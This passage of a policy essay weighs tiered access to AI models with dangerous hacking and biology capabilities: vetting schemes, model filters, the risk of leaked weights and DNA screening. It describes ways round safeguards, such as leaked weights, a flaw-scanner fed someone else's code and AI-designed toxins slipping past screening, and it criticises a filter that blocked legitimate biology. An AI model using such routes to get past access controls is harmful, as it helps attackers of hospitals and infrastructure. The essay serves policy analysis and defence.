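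Approval for the top tier makes a large difference to what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models comply with advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login. The specialised model in Daybreak Red complied with 95.0% of them. The general model complied with 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for those in Daybreak Blue, so the lower tier adds very little access to this kind of work. OpenAI designed and ran the test, which measured whether models complied, not how good their answers were.

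A developer can also sell the results of a dangerous capability without letting customers direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it for an exploit. This is the closest equivalent to a weaker chemical that still does its ordinary job. The list would still help a thief who submitted somebody else's code as their own, though, and Epoch's Firefox experiment showed that a model can turn a repair into an attack.

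Z.AI's tier for GLM-5.3 lasted only two weeks, until the company published the weights. KrASIA reports that Z.AI had reserved the model's most sensitive hacking functions for selected partners and verified users. That may explain why other customers seem to have had the model before the release.

The release also reduced the value of other companies' tiers. Most defenders could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until 6 October, about five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. The version of Mythos they could then apply for was stronger than the one GLM-5.3 had nearly matched, so the scheme still had some value. A tier for hacking ability therefore has to keep moving to newer models, unlike a licence for concentrated nitric acid, which will restrict the same hazard in ten years' time.

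An article in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on security instead. It is probably right that no given level of hacking ability can be kept from bad actors for more than a few years. Its argument is weaker against giving defenders a head start of some months, which can let them repair widely used software first.

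### Vetted access for biologists

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how much legitimate science a cautious filter can block. When the model launched in June, its filter sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new filter cut these diversions by about 85% in August, which mainly helped people with medical or educational questions. The new filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admitted that professional biologists could not yet rely on the model.

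Better filters can solve only part of this problem. A scientist who makes a live vaccine has to grow the germ it protects against, so their questions may look like an attacker's. The company also needs to know who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and approved life scientists can use the less restricted version. Anthropic developed the access programme with the US government and initially admitted only American organisations.

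OpenAI asks for similar evidence. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation has to prove its identity and describe research that fits its institutional mission. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and report any misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. European shops have the same deadline for reporting suspicious sales of explosives precursors, but they report to the authorities.

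OpenAI has a separate access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the scheme opened to American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. On one task, predicting what RNA sequences do, the best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95% of earlier scores from human experts. Approved scientists seem to gain a lot, but this result is not evidence that the checks keep dangerous people out. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for defensive work by vetted developers and government partners.

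Tiers can also cover data. Scientists must identify themselves and accept terms of use before they download anything from GISAID, an international database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, mainly to protect contributors' interests. Similar rules for the few datasets that would make a biological model most dangerous would inconvenience far fewer people than restrictions on the models. But approved users can copy a dataset as easily as weights, so the most sensitive data would be safer on a computer where researchers can analyse it but not download it.

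### Who is left out, and who decides?

A small hospital can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier with an ordinary paid plan, and the company aims to answer within two days. But access is of limited use if nobody there knows how to investigate an attack. Such a hospital would probably gain more if the security products it already buys used Mythos in the background.

Hospitals in poorer countries face more obstacles. Both companies first offered some of their most capable biology models only in the United States, and OpenAI still limits its special plan for academic laboratories to American universities, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warned that structured access could entrench inequalities among researchers, and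 recommended standard procedures for granting it. Lower prices will help somewhat. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens after the free credits, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

Governments can also close a tier without warning. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the US government to reverse its June order, which had cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models. A chemical supplier can also lose its licence, but its customers keep what they have already bought.

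In these schemes, the companies that profit from the models also decide who may use them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview. A security company that gets access may gain an advantage over a competitor that doesn't. OpenAI still writes the criteria for access to its models, although it has said that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

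Rejected applicants have few rights. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, and both companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion. A European who is refused a licence for explosives precursors can appeal to a separate body. Governments could provide a similar independent appeal for AI access, publish common criteria and audit the companies' decisions without running the schemes themselves. These measures would also make it harder for a company to favour its business partners.

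### Weights for verified users only

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, suggests extending tiers to the weights themselves. More advanced models would have to meet stricter conditions before release, and in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. Common standards would replace each developer's private judgement. The paper accepts that the idea would require "careful new design".

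The proposal would give approved users most of the advantages of an open-weight model, including privacy for hospitals and full access to the model's internals for researchers.

Tiering access to model weights is difficult because one user's copy can supply everyone else. Someone who steals a drum of licensed chemical has only that drum, and its owner can see that it is missing. Weights can be copied without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can share them with the whole world. Meta vetted the researchers who received LLaMA, but the weights were still copied and shared publicly.

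The risk grows quickly with the number of users. Suppose, as an invented example, that each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the weights. Then:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.999^(number of organisations)

The chance is 18% with 200 organisations, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Organisations that hold the weights may also attract more attacks. Techzine reports a similar warning about Glasswing from Justin Beals, the founder of a security firm, but Glasswing's members have only accounts, which Anthropic can close.

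A leak matters less if a rival is about to publish an equally good model. Over five months, the chance of a leak from 200 organisations in this example is only 8%. Verified access to weights could therefore be reasonable for a few dozen well-defended laboratories that need to study a model closely. It would not be a safe way to give thousands of hospitals a model that would remain dangerous for years.

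Özcan and colleagues compare their idea to restricted medical databases, but some of those databases don't give out copies of their data. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, runs scientists' code on the records without giving the scientists copies. This is much closer to Shevlane's structured access than to a restricted download.

A developer could also send encrypted weights that run only on approved chips. Google already sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on customers' premises. This setup can keep a hospital's data on site, but the hospital can't freely inspect or change the model. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protections on chips they could physically handle.

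### Controls on the steps after the model

Tiered access works best where a supplier has to do something for each customer and can refuse further requests. Companies that host AI models are in this position, as are DNA suppliers and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, however, they can run the model without the developer, who can no longer refuse their requests.

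To make a virus, an attacker with downloaded weights still needs biological materials, equipment and somewhere to work. A DNA supplier can check an order in the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a leaked one or a textbook. Laboratories that accept remote orders could also verify their customers and review risky experiments. Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment. Makers of such equipment could require authorisation for hazardous jobs, as the White House will for machines that print DNA.

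Suppose that checks on access to a model stop half of all capable attackers, and that DNA screening independently stops four in five. Together they let 10% through. If the weights leak, the access checks no longer work and 20% get through. Without DNA screening, the same leak would let all of them through. These numbers are also invented, but they show why relying only on control of the model is risky.

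Controls on physical steps also have gaps. Many DNA buyers face no mandatory screening, and AI can help people disguise what they order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers found that some AI-designed variants of known toxins could get past screening software, and they worked with suppliers to close most of the gap. Screening also does little to stop someone who already has a dangerous germ.

Hacking has no comparable physical step. An attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, and can rent more computing power cheaply. Identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges make it harder to collect a ransom, but they don't stop someone who wants to shut down a hospital for its own sake. Once the weights of a strong hacking model are public, protection depends mainly on how quickly the hospital and its suppliers can repair their systems, and on whether the hospital can keep treating patients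 when an attack succeeds.
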